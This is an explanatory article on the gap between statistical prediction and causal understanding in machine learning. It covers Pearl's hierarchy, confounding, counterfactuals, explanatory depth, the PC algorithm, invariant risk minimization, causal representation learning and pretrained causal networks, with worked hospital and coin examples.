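# Causal Understanding and Statistical Prediction in Machine Learning: Can Systems Be Built to Seek Causes?

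## The difference between predicting an outcome and explaining it

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a mathematical model to examples so that it gives useful answers on new cases. Most of these models are predictors, which take some facts about a case and return a probability or a best guess for another fact, such as whether a patient will recover or which word comes next. Causal inference, a related discipline spread across statistics, epidemiology, economics, computer science and philosophy, studies what happens when somebody changes something. Both start from data, but a model can be excellent at prediction and useless for working out the effects of a change. For example, a forecaster can predict rain fairly well by watching a barometer, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain.

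In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts the questions people ask of data into three levels. The lowest is association, a statistical relation between variables that are only observed. It is written P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X holds. For example, shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The middle level is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, as a shop does when it doubles the price of toothpaste. The resulting distribution is written P(Y | do(X)). The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it.

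### One treatment, seen and done

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
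| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The bottom row shows the association between treatment and recovery, with 50% of treated patients recovering and 70% of untreated ones. These are the right figures for predicting who will still be ill next month from the prescription list alone. But they are a bad guide to prescribing, because the drug raised recovery by ten points among both severe and mild patients. Treated patients did worse overall because doctors gave the drug mostly to sicker people.

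Severity is a confounder in this example, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. In the hospital's graph, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery.

Now suppose the hospital gives the drug to everyone. In the graph, that policy erases the arrow from severity to treatment, since severity no longer affects who gets the drug. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, derive the result from what the policy leaves alone. The share of severe patients stays the same, and so does the chance of recovery for a patient of a given severity with or without the drug. Write X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity. Averaging over severity then yields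 the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z of Z

If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 65%. If no one took it, the rate would be 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 55%. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, whereas the raw comparison showed a drop of twenty.

The misleading figures come from ordinary conditional probability, which uses the same recovery rates but weights them by P(Z = z | X), the mix of patients who happened to get the drug, which gives 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 50%. The difference between seeing and doing comes entirely from those weights. A randomised trial removes it by assigning the drug with a coin toss, so that treated and untreated patients have the same mix of severity and no adjustment is needed.

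Confounding can just as easily make a treatment look better than it is. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs an example in which 74% of people who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. Survival is higher among those who take it because physicians prescribe it for a symptom that develops only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, most of whom would have survived without it.

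### The same table can support the opposite decision

Whether to split the data into groups depends on what causes what. Suppose the hospital's table stays the same, but nurses recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the drug itself can make the disease severe. The arrow now runs from treatment to severity. No arrow enters treatment, so there is nothing to adjust for, and the bottom row correctly shows that the drug cuts recovery from 70% to 50%. Comparing patients of equal severity would hide the main way the drug does harm, which is by making the disease severe.

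Pearl and colleagues make this point with a drug study of 700 patients. When the patients are divided by sex, the drug looks harmful overall (78% recover with it, 83% without), but applying the adjustment formula gives recovery rates of about 83% with the drug and 78% without. They then swap the drug and no-drug columns and replace sex with blood pressure measured at the end of the study. In that version, the combined figures are the correct ones to use. Choosing the right figures in each case requires knowledge beyond the numbers about how the data came about, for instance that a drug can change blood pressure but not sex.

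Adjusting for a variable can even create an association between two others that are independent. This happens when the variable is a collider, meaning that both of the others affect it. Selecting cases by the value of a collider has the same effect. The textbook's example is a pair of coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and learns that the first coin fell tails knows that the second fell heads. Similarly, an analyst who studies only patients admitted to a hospital may find an association between two unrelated conditions if each can lead to admission.

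The backdoor criterion, the textbook's rule for choosing what to adjust for, guards against these errors, but only if the causal graph is right. It excludes anything the treatment affects and requires the chosen variables to block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. A study can sometimes meet these requirements even when a variable is missing. If social class affects both a patient's weight and the choice to take a drug, and affects recovery only through weight, an analyst who never measured class can still get the right answer by adjusting for weight.

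### What would have happened otherwise

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not how. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and chance. The graph and equations that generate a set of data are its mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues formally define an intervention as replacing one equation with a constant and leaving the others unchanged. They illustrate this with the sum and difference of two dice. If we see that the sum is two, the difference must be zero, because both dice show one. If someone instead writes down "two" as the sum regardless of what the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero is still one in six.

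Equations also make counterfactuals computable. Suppose a student's test score is Y = 2X + U, where X is the hours of tutoring and U stands for everything else about the student. One student had an hour of tutoring and scored 5. What would the score have been without it? The calculation takes three steps:

1. Use what happened to infer the unknown part. From 5 = 2 × 1 + U, it follows that U = 3.
2. Change the equation for X, setting X = 0.
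3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred U, which gives Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The first step makes this a question about one student. If U averages 1 across the school, abolishing tutoring would produce an average score of 1, but that would be a poor estimate for a student whose U is known to be 3.

An example from *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) shows that the upper two levels, intervention and counterfactual, can give different results. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so the average effect of calling tails instead of heads is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

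Counterfactual questions are also harder to answer from evidence than questions about interventions. Suppose a severe patient at the original hospital took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether the drug caused the recovery. Let U be a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each patient. In one possible model, severe patients recover with the drug if U is below 0.4 and without it if U is below 0.3. Three quarters of those who recovered on the drug would then have recovered anyway. In a second model, they recover with the drug if U is below 0.4 and without it if U is *above* 0.7. Every one of those recoveries then depended on the drug, which also prevents recovery in the 30% who would have recovered without it. The two models have the same graph, fit the hospital's table equally well, and predict identical results for any randomised trial. Yet the probability that the drug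 caused the patient's recovery is 25% in the first and 100% in the second. Wang and colleagues explain that the answer depends on how a person's outcome with treatment relates to the same person's outcome without it, and no trial observes both.

Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer, such as what share of the patients whom the hospital's doctors chose to treat would have recovered without treatment. If severity is the only confounder, the answer is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 40%, compared with the 50% who did recover. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, describe work showing that experimenters can sample a quantity of this kind directly, through a procedure called counterfactual randomisation. Experiments can therefore answer some questions at the top level, though still not the one about the single recovered patient.

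### Explanatory depth

Philosophers of science use the same machinery to say what makes one explanation better than another. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue that we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, which means answering "what if things had been different?" questions. On their account, an explanation is deeper when it correctly answers a wider range of these questions.

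An equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives gives a shallow explanation of that height. It explains because, within limits, it correctly gives the height the plant would have reached with more of either. It is shallow because it fails if someone pours on the whole season's water in the last week or damages the plant with a high-pressure hose, whereas a theory of the plant's physiology would presumably still hold. Galileo's law of falling bodies is similarly shallow compared with Newton's theory. Galileo's law relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, but only near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also cover a drop on Mars and show what Galileo's law depends on.

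A generalisation does not explain more deeply just because it covers more subjects. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases with the word "and" would produce a statement that applies to many more things than either law alone but answers no further question about why a stone took three seconds to fall. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a generalisation must hold under some relevant intervention to explain anything, and the one that links barometric pressure to rain does not.

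The philosopher Michael Strevens measures depth differently. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his method as starting from the full physical story of an event and removing everything that made no difference to whether it occurred. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, would leave out the exact path of each shard. What remains must describe one kind of process at the level of fundamental physics, so an account that groups thrown rocks with sonic booms fails. Depth therefore comes from discarding detail within this constraint, whereas for Hitchcock and Woodward it comes from covering more possible changes. Some critics find Strevens's idea of one kind of physical process vague, and others argue that counting what-if questions, as Hitchcock and Woodward do, will always favour the most microscopic description available.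 The range of what-if questions is still the more practical measure for a machine, because an examiner can change something and check the answer.

By that measure, a predictor can be perfect and have almost no explanatory depth. A predictor that knows only whether a patient in the original hospital took the drug would give a 50% chance of recovery for treated patients and 70% for untreated ones. No predictor using only that fact can do better, and the figures will stay right as long as the doctors keep their prescribing habits. But if the hospital stops prescribing the drug because of these figures, the predictor will give every patient a 70% chance of recovery, while the actual recovery rate falls from 60% to 55%.

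Hitchcock and Woodward give an example that will be familiar to anyone who has fitted a flexible curve to data. They start with Galileo's law, h = at², and add to the left-hand side the product (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ), where h₀ to hₙ are particular heights. At each of those heights the product is zero, because one of its brackets is zero, so the altered law agrees exactly with Galileo's. Between those heights it can be badly wrong. A test that dropped objects only from the listed heights would never find the fault, yet the altered law would be no use for predicting a drop from slightly higher up.

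A deep theory that leaves out local detail may predict less accurately than a shallow rule fitted to local data. Hitchcock and Woodward cite old-fashioned institutional economics, which often described particular firms and markets better than the more explanatory theory that followed it. Choosing models by accuracy alone will therefore sometimes mean choosing the shallower one.

### What training minimises

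To train an ordinary predictor, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the correct answer. They choose a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss, which measures how wrong the function's output is. An algorithm then changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss over the examples.

In the hospital example, let the input be treatment and the output be a probability of recovery, q. Under the usual loss, a patient who recovers adds −log q and one who does not adds −log(1 − q). Half of the treated patients recovered, so their average loss is −0.5 log q − 0.5 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.5. For untreated patients, the minimum is at q = 0.7. In general, a model gets the best possible score by reproducing P(Y | X), and the calculation never includes do(X). Testing the model on patients held back from training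 will not expose the problem, because the same doctors decided whom to treat according to the same habits.

With severity added to the inputs, the model can learn all four recovery rates in the table, which the adjustment formula uses. Pearl says that deep learning excels at estimating such quantities from sparse data, so a predictor can be a useful part of a causal analysis. But the decision to adjust depends on whether severity came before or after the drug, and the loss is the same in both cases. More sophisticated objectives of the same kind have the same limitation. Pearl argues that a system that optimises any property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, remains at the level of association. Bareinboim and colleagues also classify learning from fixed examples as association, but they place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives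 rewards for the results, under intervention.

A language model is a neural network whose training begins in the same way, with the goal of predicting text. Software cuts a large body of writing into short pieces called tokens. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the network gives "recovered" a probability of 0.5 in "the patient took the drug and recovered", the loss at that word is 0.69. A probability of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.36. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, and with reinforcement learning. In a common form called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward when a program confirms its final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward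 whether the model reached it by identifying the cause or by relying on something else that happened to give the right answer.

A model trained only to predict may still contain causal knowledge, because the training objective defines success without specifying how the network achieves it. Written text is also unusual data, in that it includes many trial reports, repair manuals and arguments about what caused what. A network might therefore predict text better by representing some of the mechanisms it describes. But training would produce those representations only because they lowered the loss, and anything else that lowered it as much would have met the objective equally well.

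### What seeking causes would add

Suppose a system is given the hospital's table without the dates. Severity may have influenced who got the drug, or the drug may have influenced severity, and a graph of either kind fits the table. Both graphs predict the next patient's record equally well, and another million records of the same kind would not change that. A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues establishes that such ties are normal in passive data. Choosing the correct graph would not reduce prediction error on these records, so training a system only to minimise that error does not favour the correct graph over the other.

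A small experiment would distinguish the two graphs. A coin toss would decide whether each of the next 400 patients gets the drug, so about 200 would get it. If severity came first, roughly 130 of the treated patients and 110 of the untreated should recover; if the drug came first, roughly 100 and 140. A system that seeks causes would choose this experiment over a million free records because the expected result depends on which graph is correct. Seeking, in this sense, refers to how a system selects its evidence and doesn't require anything like human curiosity.

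A system built to explain outcomes would also have to choose between accounts that fit the records equally well. It should favour the one more likely to describe how the records arose, and report a tie when it has no grounds for choosing. Testing whether a system does this requires a second score in addition to predictive accuracy. One such score is mechanism recovery, which measures how closely the graph and equations that a system states match the true ones. It can only be used when the true graph and equations are known, as they are in a simulation but rarely are in a hospital.

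A well-chosen experiment can show that a change works without explaining why. Internet companies constantly run randomised trials to learn which version of a page gets more clicks, and the results are sound evidence about the effect of an intervention. But a company can run thousands of these trials and adopt every winning version without learning why any of them got more clicks, so when the page or its visitors change, it has to guess again which version will do better.

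## Learning causal structure from data

Different causal structures can produce the same data. Suppose two binary variables, X and Y, are each 1 in half of all records and agree in 90% of them. A fair coin might set X, with Y copying X 90% of the time, or the coin might set Y, with X copying Y. Either way, both variables are 1 in 45% of records and both are 0 in another 45%, while each kind of mismatch makes up 5%. But the two mechanisms give different results if someone sets X to 1. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 if X causes Y, but 0.5 if Y causes X, because changing X then has no effect on Y. A hidden coin that influences both variables could also produce these records, and the probability would again be 0.5.

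More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 90% more precise. Learning causes from them requires adding something the records do not contain, and methods for learning causal structure differ mainly in what they add.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one of Pearl's three levels leaves some questions at higher levels open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions still exist. In one, a fair coin determines X, and Y always equals X, so the results of interventions are enough to answer every counterfactual question.

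The "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from passive data to interventions has no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces the same passive data but a different result under some intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on one another, the second model can have a single hidden variable that causes them all, with none of them affecting any other.

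Researchers do learn causes from passive data, which the theorem allows if they add assumptions, but the data cannot fully confirm those assumptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* a companion result about inferring counterfactuals from experiments. The exceptional models, in which experimental results determine the counterfactuals, are so sparse that no amount of statistical evidence could confirm that a real system is one of them, even if the order in which the variables arose is known. Ibeling and Icard conclude that assumptions strong enough to allow causal inference in general cannot be verified statistically. Researchers therefore need some other reason to believe these assumptions, such as knowing how the data were produced.

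### Finding arrows with independence tests

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, looks for traces of the causal graph in the pattern of independencies. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Test each pair for independence. If a pair is independent, remove its line and note that nothing had to be held fixed.
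3. Test the remaining pairs again among records that share the same value of a third variable, then of two others, and so on. Whenever a pair turns out independent, remove its line and note which variables were held fixed.
4. Find pairs that have no line between them but are both joined to the same middle variable. If the middle variable was not among those held fixed when the pair came apart, it is a collider, so point both lines at it.
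5. Add an arrowhead to any other line if the opposite direction would create a loop or another collider.

In the previous section's example, X and Z are coins and Y is a bell that rings if either lands heads. The coins are independent, so step 2 removes the line between them. The bell always rings when X is heads and rings half the time when X is tails, so the line between X and Y stays. The line between Y and Z stays for the same reason. Step 3 removes neither line. Among tosses where Z is tails, for example, the bell rings exactly when X is heads. That leaves X — Y — Z. Because X and Z are independent with nothing held fixed, step 4 makes Y a collider and the output is X → Y ← Z, which is correct. Any other arrangement of arrows on those two lines would have made the coins associated.

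Now suppose that a fair coin sets X, Y matches X nine times in ten, and Z matches Y nine times in ten. X and Z agree in 82% of records (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so all three pairs are associated and step 2 removes no lines. In step 3, the algorithm holds Y fixed. Z is 1 in 90% of the records where Y is 1, and 0 in 90% of the records where Y is 0, whatever the value of X. The algorithm therefore removes the line between X and Z. Because Y was held fixed to separate them, Y is not a collider. With no arrows to work from, step 5 adds none, and the algorithm's output is X — Y — Z.

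No independence test could improve on this, because two other mechanisms produce the same records. The coin could set Z, with Y copying Z and X copying Y, or it could set Y, with X and Z each copying Y.

| True graph | X and Z overall | X and Z with Y held fixed | Output of PC | Chance that Z = 1 after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Associated | Independent | X — Y — Z | 82% |
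| X ← Y ← Z | Associated | Independent | X — Y — Z | 50% |
| X ← Y → Z | Associated | Independent | X — Y — Z | 50% |
| X → Y ← Z (coins and bell) | Independent | Associated | X → Y ← Z | 50% |

Graphs that imply the same independencies, like the first three in the table, are Markov equivalent. According to *A fast PC algorithm for high dimensional causal discovery with multi-core PCs* (2015), graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same lines and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no line between them. Bareinboim and colleagues show why this matters with two opposite chains, which can produce the same passive data but imply different effects of setting X. An experiment that set Y would distinguish all three equivalent graphs.

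An extra variable can help the algorithm orient a line. If the bell also wakes a dog, W, the algorithm can orient the line between them as Y → W, because the opposite arrow would have made Y a collider between X and W, and step 4 would have found it. But in the hospital's table, each pair of variables among severity, treatment and recovery remains associated when the third is held fixed, so PC returns a triangle with no arrowheads. Six graphs fit that triangle, including the two that led to opposite conclusions about the drug.

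### How the assumptions fail

The 2015 paper on the fast PC algorithm lists three assumptions. The causal Markov condition means that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it doesn't affect. Faithfulness means that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of any two recorded variables. The algorithm also needs enough records for its tests to be accurate.

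**A hidden common cause.** Suppose a coin toss decides which patients join an exercise programme (X), and the programme affects recovery (Y). Staff also measure each patient's grip strength on arrival (Z). General health affects both grip strength and recovery, but nobody records it. The programme and grip strength are independent, and recovery is associated with each, so PC returns X → Y ← Z. This graph wrongly implies that grip strength affects recovery, and a hospital relying on it might train patients' grip to help them recover.

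**Cancelling effects.** Suppose the programme (X) makes people burn more energy, which lowers their weight (Z), but also increases their appetite (Y), which raises their weight by the same amount. The programme and weight are then independent, so PC removes the line between them. It again returns X → Y ← Z, with the arrow between appetite and weight pointing the wrong way.

With too few records, PC can return the wrong graph. If each variable in the chain X → Y → Z copies the previous one only 60% of the time, X and Z agree in 52% of records. With 200 records, a standard test will usually detect both of the 60% links but miss the 52% association about nine times in ten. PC then treats X and Z as independent with nothing held fixed, and again returns X → Y ← Z. Detecting the weak association four times in five would take about 5,000 records.

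In each case, the output looks exactly like the correct graph for the coins and the bell, so readers cannot tell from the graph whether an arrowhead is true or false.

Researchers have modified the algorithm to reduce these errors. *Quantum-enhanced causal discovery for a small number of samples* (2025) notes that a variant called FCI applies to cases with hidden confounders. In *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, Ramsey and Spirtes (2012) split faithfulness into one part that supports the lines and another that supports the arrowheads. Their Conservative PC algorithm assumes the first part so that it can test the second, and it leaves a line undirected if the test fails. In simulations with realistic numbers of records, it produced significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC and ran almost as fast.

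Ibeling and Icard cite a known result that, for any fixed graph, effects cancel exactly with probability zero if their strengths come from a smooth distribution. But a test on finite data cannot distinguish exact cancellation from near cancellation. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) explains that reliable results require the relevant correlations to exceed roughly √(log p / n), where p is the number of variables and n the number of records. For 20 variables and 1,000 records, that is about 0.05. In bad cases, the number of records must grow faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Some systems are also designed so that effects cancel. For example, a good thermostat makes indoor temperature nearly independent of outdoor temperature.

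Stronger assumptions can determine the direction of causal arrows that independence tests leave open. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews methods that restrict the form of the equations and the noise. Suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y is X plus independent noise spread evenly over the same range. The best straight line for predicting Y from X leaves errors with the same spread at every value of X. The best line for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2. When Y is 0, X can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the error can be as large as 1. When Y is 2, X must be 1, so there is no error. The error in this direction depends on Y, so if the mechanism is linear with independent noise, it must run from X to Y.

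The trick fails if the variables are Gaussian (follow a bell curve), because the errors are then independent in both directions. Ibeling and Icard note that passive data determine the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because another mechanism always fits the same data and only the assumptions rule it out. For example, Y could affect X with noise that shrinks as Y moves away from zero.

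### Comparing several environments

A different approach is to collect data under several conditions, such as at different hospitals or with different cameras. If the mechanism that produces an outcome from its direct causes is the same everywhere, then a predictor based on those causes should work equally well everywhere. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. It should be detectable because it is more useful under some conditions than others.

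Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz turned this idea into a training method, usually called IRM, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They tested it on images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below five or not, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matched its label only 75% of the time. They coloured the images so colour matched the label in 90% of one training environment and 80% of another, but only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 87% in training but 17% on the test, while a network trained with IRM scored 71% and 67%.

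The method treats the network as a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, followed by a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Write R_e for the average loss in environment e. The ideal objective, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets it out, is:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments, subject to w being the best possible classifier for Φ in every one of them

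Colour fails the condition because the best prediction from colour alone is 90% confident in the first environment and 80% in the second, so no single classifier that uses only colour is best in both. Shape meets it because the best prediction from shape is 75% confident in each.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment at each step of training. In practice, researchers replace it with a penalty, and *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the resulting objective for a network h:

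minimise Σ [ R_e(h) + α × (slope of R_e(t × h) at t = 1)² ]

The slope measures how multiplying the network's output by a number slightly different from 1 would change the loss in one environment. If the slope is zero, small rescalings do not lower the loss. Requiring a zero slope is much weaker than requiring the best classifier, and α sets how heavily the zero-slope requirement counts.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the guarantee behind invariant risk minimization can be weak. For linear classifiers, it requires more training environments than shortcut features, a condition that *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also reports. This is impractical for photographs, which may contain thousands of possible shortcuts. For more flexible networks, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that uses the stable features on almost all training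 inputs and the ordinary, shortcut-based solution on the rest. Its penalty is close to zero, but in a test environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all inputs fall where it uses the shortcut, so it fails under the kind of change the method was meant to handle. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of the method can miss the right features even on simple problems modelled on the original example.

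Later experiments were also discouraging. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), ordinary training on coloured digits gave an average loss of 0.36 in training and 1.44 on the test. One implementation of IRM avoided the shortcut only by learning nothing, with a loss of 0.69 on both, the same as answering "50%" every time. An ideal predictor had losses of 0.57 in training and 0.58 on the test, so it was possible to do better. The paper's own alternative to IRM came closer to this ideal, at 0.64 to 0.66 on the test.

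Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, ran the broadest comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They gave ordinary training and competing methods the same tuning effort on seven image datasets. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also stressed that researchers must say how they choose settings such as the size of the penalty. Choosing them by looking at the test environment uses information that the method is supposed to do without.

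Comparing environments can expose a shortcut if the environments differ in the right way, but the IRM penalty does not reliably produce a better predictor. Even if IRM worked perfectly, it would return a predictor, not a causal graph. For example, a symptom can predict a disease equally well in every hospital if the disease is equally common in each, even though treating the symptom would not cure the disease.

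### When the variables themselves are unknown

The PC algorithm starts with columns that are already labelled, such as "treatment" or "recovery". But a photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. In *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf and colleagues described the problem of recovering both the causal variables, such as the position of a ball and the angle of a lamp, and the graph that connects them. In the usual formulation, hidden variables follow a structural causal model, an unknown function turns them into an image, and the learner receives only the images.

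Passively collected images are even less informative about causal structure than passively collected tables. Suppose two hidden variables, A and B, are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A network that learned the second pair could reproduce every image as well as one that learned A and B. But an intervention that changed only A, such as moving the ball, would change both of the network's variables, so the network could not represent it as a change to one of them. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can separate independent factors from passive data without assumptions about the data or the model. They also trained more than 12,000 networks and found that the settings and the random starting values often mattered more than the choice of method.

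Schölkopf and colleagues propose using changes in the data to distinguish a correct representation from a scrambled one. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that when conditions change, usually only a few mechanisms change. If somebody moves the lamp, a correct representation should need an update in one place, while a scrambled one would need several.

Later work established how many interventions are enough. Squires and colleagues (2023) studied the case where both the hidden mechanisms and the function that produces the observations are linear. They proved that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the variables and their graph, and that in the worst case this many are necessary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) allowed the mechanisms and the function to be nonlinear, and proved that two different interventions on each variable are enough under certain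 technical conditions. The learner need not know which variable each intervention targeted. In both results, the variables are recovered in an arbitrary order and on an arbitrary scale, so a person still has to work out which one is the lamp.

A scene with ten hidden variables would thus need ten or twenty suitably different sets of images. Laboratories that edit one gene at a time can sometimes supply such data, but collections of internet photographs generally cannot, because nobody knows what changed between pictures. The theorems also assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they establish what could be learned in principle, not how well a given network will perform.

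### Networks pretrained on simulated mechanisms

The newest methods move most of the work into simulation. A prior-data fitted network is a neural network that takes in a whole table of data and answers a question about it in one pass, without any further training. Researchers first train it on millions of artificial tables. To make the network estimate causal effects, they repeat four steps:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random.
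2. Generate a table of passive data from it.
3. Set the treatment from outside in the same model and record the outcomes.
4. Show the network the passive table, ask it to predict those outcomes, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error.

The loss is the usual one for prediction, but the correct answers now come from do(X). In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this change by training a second network on the same simulated models to predict outcomes without intervention. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than this second network on six kinds of causal graph. It performed about as well as methods that received the true graph, even though it has only 7.3 million parameters and trained for 48 hours on a single graphics card. The researchers suggest that the network may first work out the graph and then make the right adjustment,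 but they did not look inside it to check.

The hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks. Suppose researchers trained one on simulated models in which X causes Y half the time and Y causes X the other half, then gave it the table from the start of this section. Both directions fit the table equally well, so the best answer for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. If X had caused Y in 90% of the simulated models, the best answer would be 0.86, even though the user's data are the same. The collection of simulated models, called the prior, plays the role that explicit assumptions play in PC, but it is set in the code that generated the training data, which a user may never read.

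Developers have chosen different priors. Do-PFN's prior includes models with hidden confounders, whose effects passive data cannot determine. The hope is that the network will output wide uncertainty in such cases, and it did so in Robertson and colleagues' simulated test. Their mathematical guarantee covers only average performance on the prior, and they say that it does not make every causal effect estimable. Balazadeh and colleagues, in *CausalPFN* (2025), instead used only simulated models that satisfy ignorability, meaning that the recorded variables account for all confounding. Given the same table, with no other variables recorded, such a network should output 0.9. A third network, CausalFM, has separate versions for different sets of assumptions.

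CausalPFN had the best average rank on 310 standard tasks. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) later compared all three networks with conventional methods on data about a job-training programme. Cresswell also worked on CausalPFN. The data described real people but used simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known. Of the conventional methods in the table below, the T-learner fits separate predictors to treated and untreated people and subtracts one prediction from the other, and inverse propensity weighting reweights the records to balance the two groups.

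| Method | Error in average effect, larger sample | Error in average effect, smaller sample | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

CausalPFN roughly matched the best conventional methods in about a hundredth of the T-learner's time, while Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates of the effect almost to zero. But the benchmark generates outcomes from the recorded variables alone, so it satisfies by construction the ignorability that CausalPFN assumes. The result is good evidence that CausalPFN calculates well when ignorability holds, but it doesn't show how the method performs when ignorability fails.

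In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) generated 40 simulated worlds and, in each, kept the true effect the same while changing which variables the methods were given. One view included the confounder. The other three included something that can stand in for it, such as a variable on the path from treatment to outcome. TabPFN, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction, had the lowest error in three of the four views when combined with an explicit formula for that view, such as the adjustment formula. CausalFM, a pretrained causal network, had the lowest error in the fourth.

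They also altered the worlds to test whether the estimates would respond correctly. When they reversed the confounding but left the treatment's effect unchanged, CausalPFN's estimates changed when they should have stayed the same. When they doubled the effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not change to match. The combinations of TabPFN and a formula generally did better on both tests. Most methods became much less accurate when the confounder was hidden and nothing replaced it.

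Another test used data from three real randomised trials. Methods had to estimate the effect of treatment on something measured before the treatment began, which must be zero. CausalFM had the lowest error in one of the trials. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that shrinks all its estimates towards zero will do well whenever the true effect is zero.

A prior can also introduce bias even when it doesn't exclude the truth. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), by Melnychuk and colleagues, traces a systematic error in some of these networks to their training data. Stith and colleagues explain that the simulated models mostly had little confounding, so the networks tend to underestimate it in real data. Melnychuk and colleagues propose a correction to apply after the network gives its answer.

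A user could go wrong by giving CausalPFN the hospital's undated table. CausalPFN treats the recorded variables as preceding treatment, so it should adjust for severity and estimate that the drug helps. If the drug had changed severity before nurses recorded it, that conclusion would be wrong. CausalPFN could not detect the error, and its stated uncertainty would shrink as the table grew.

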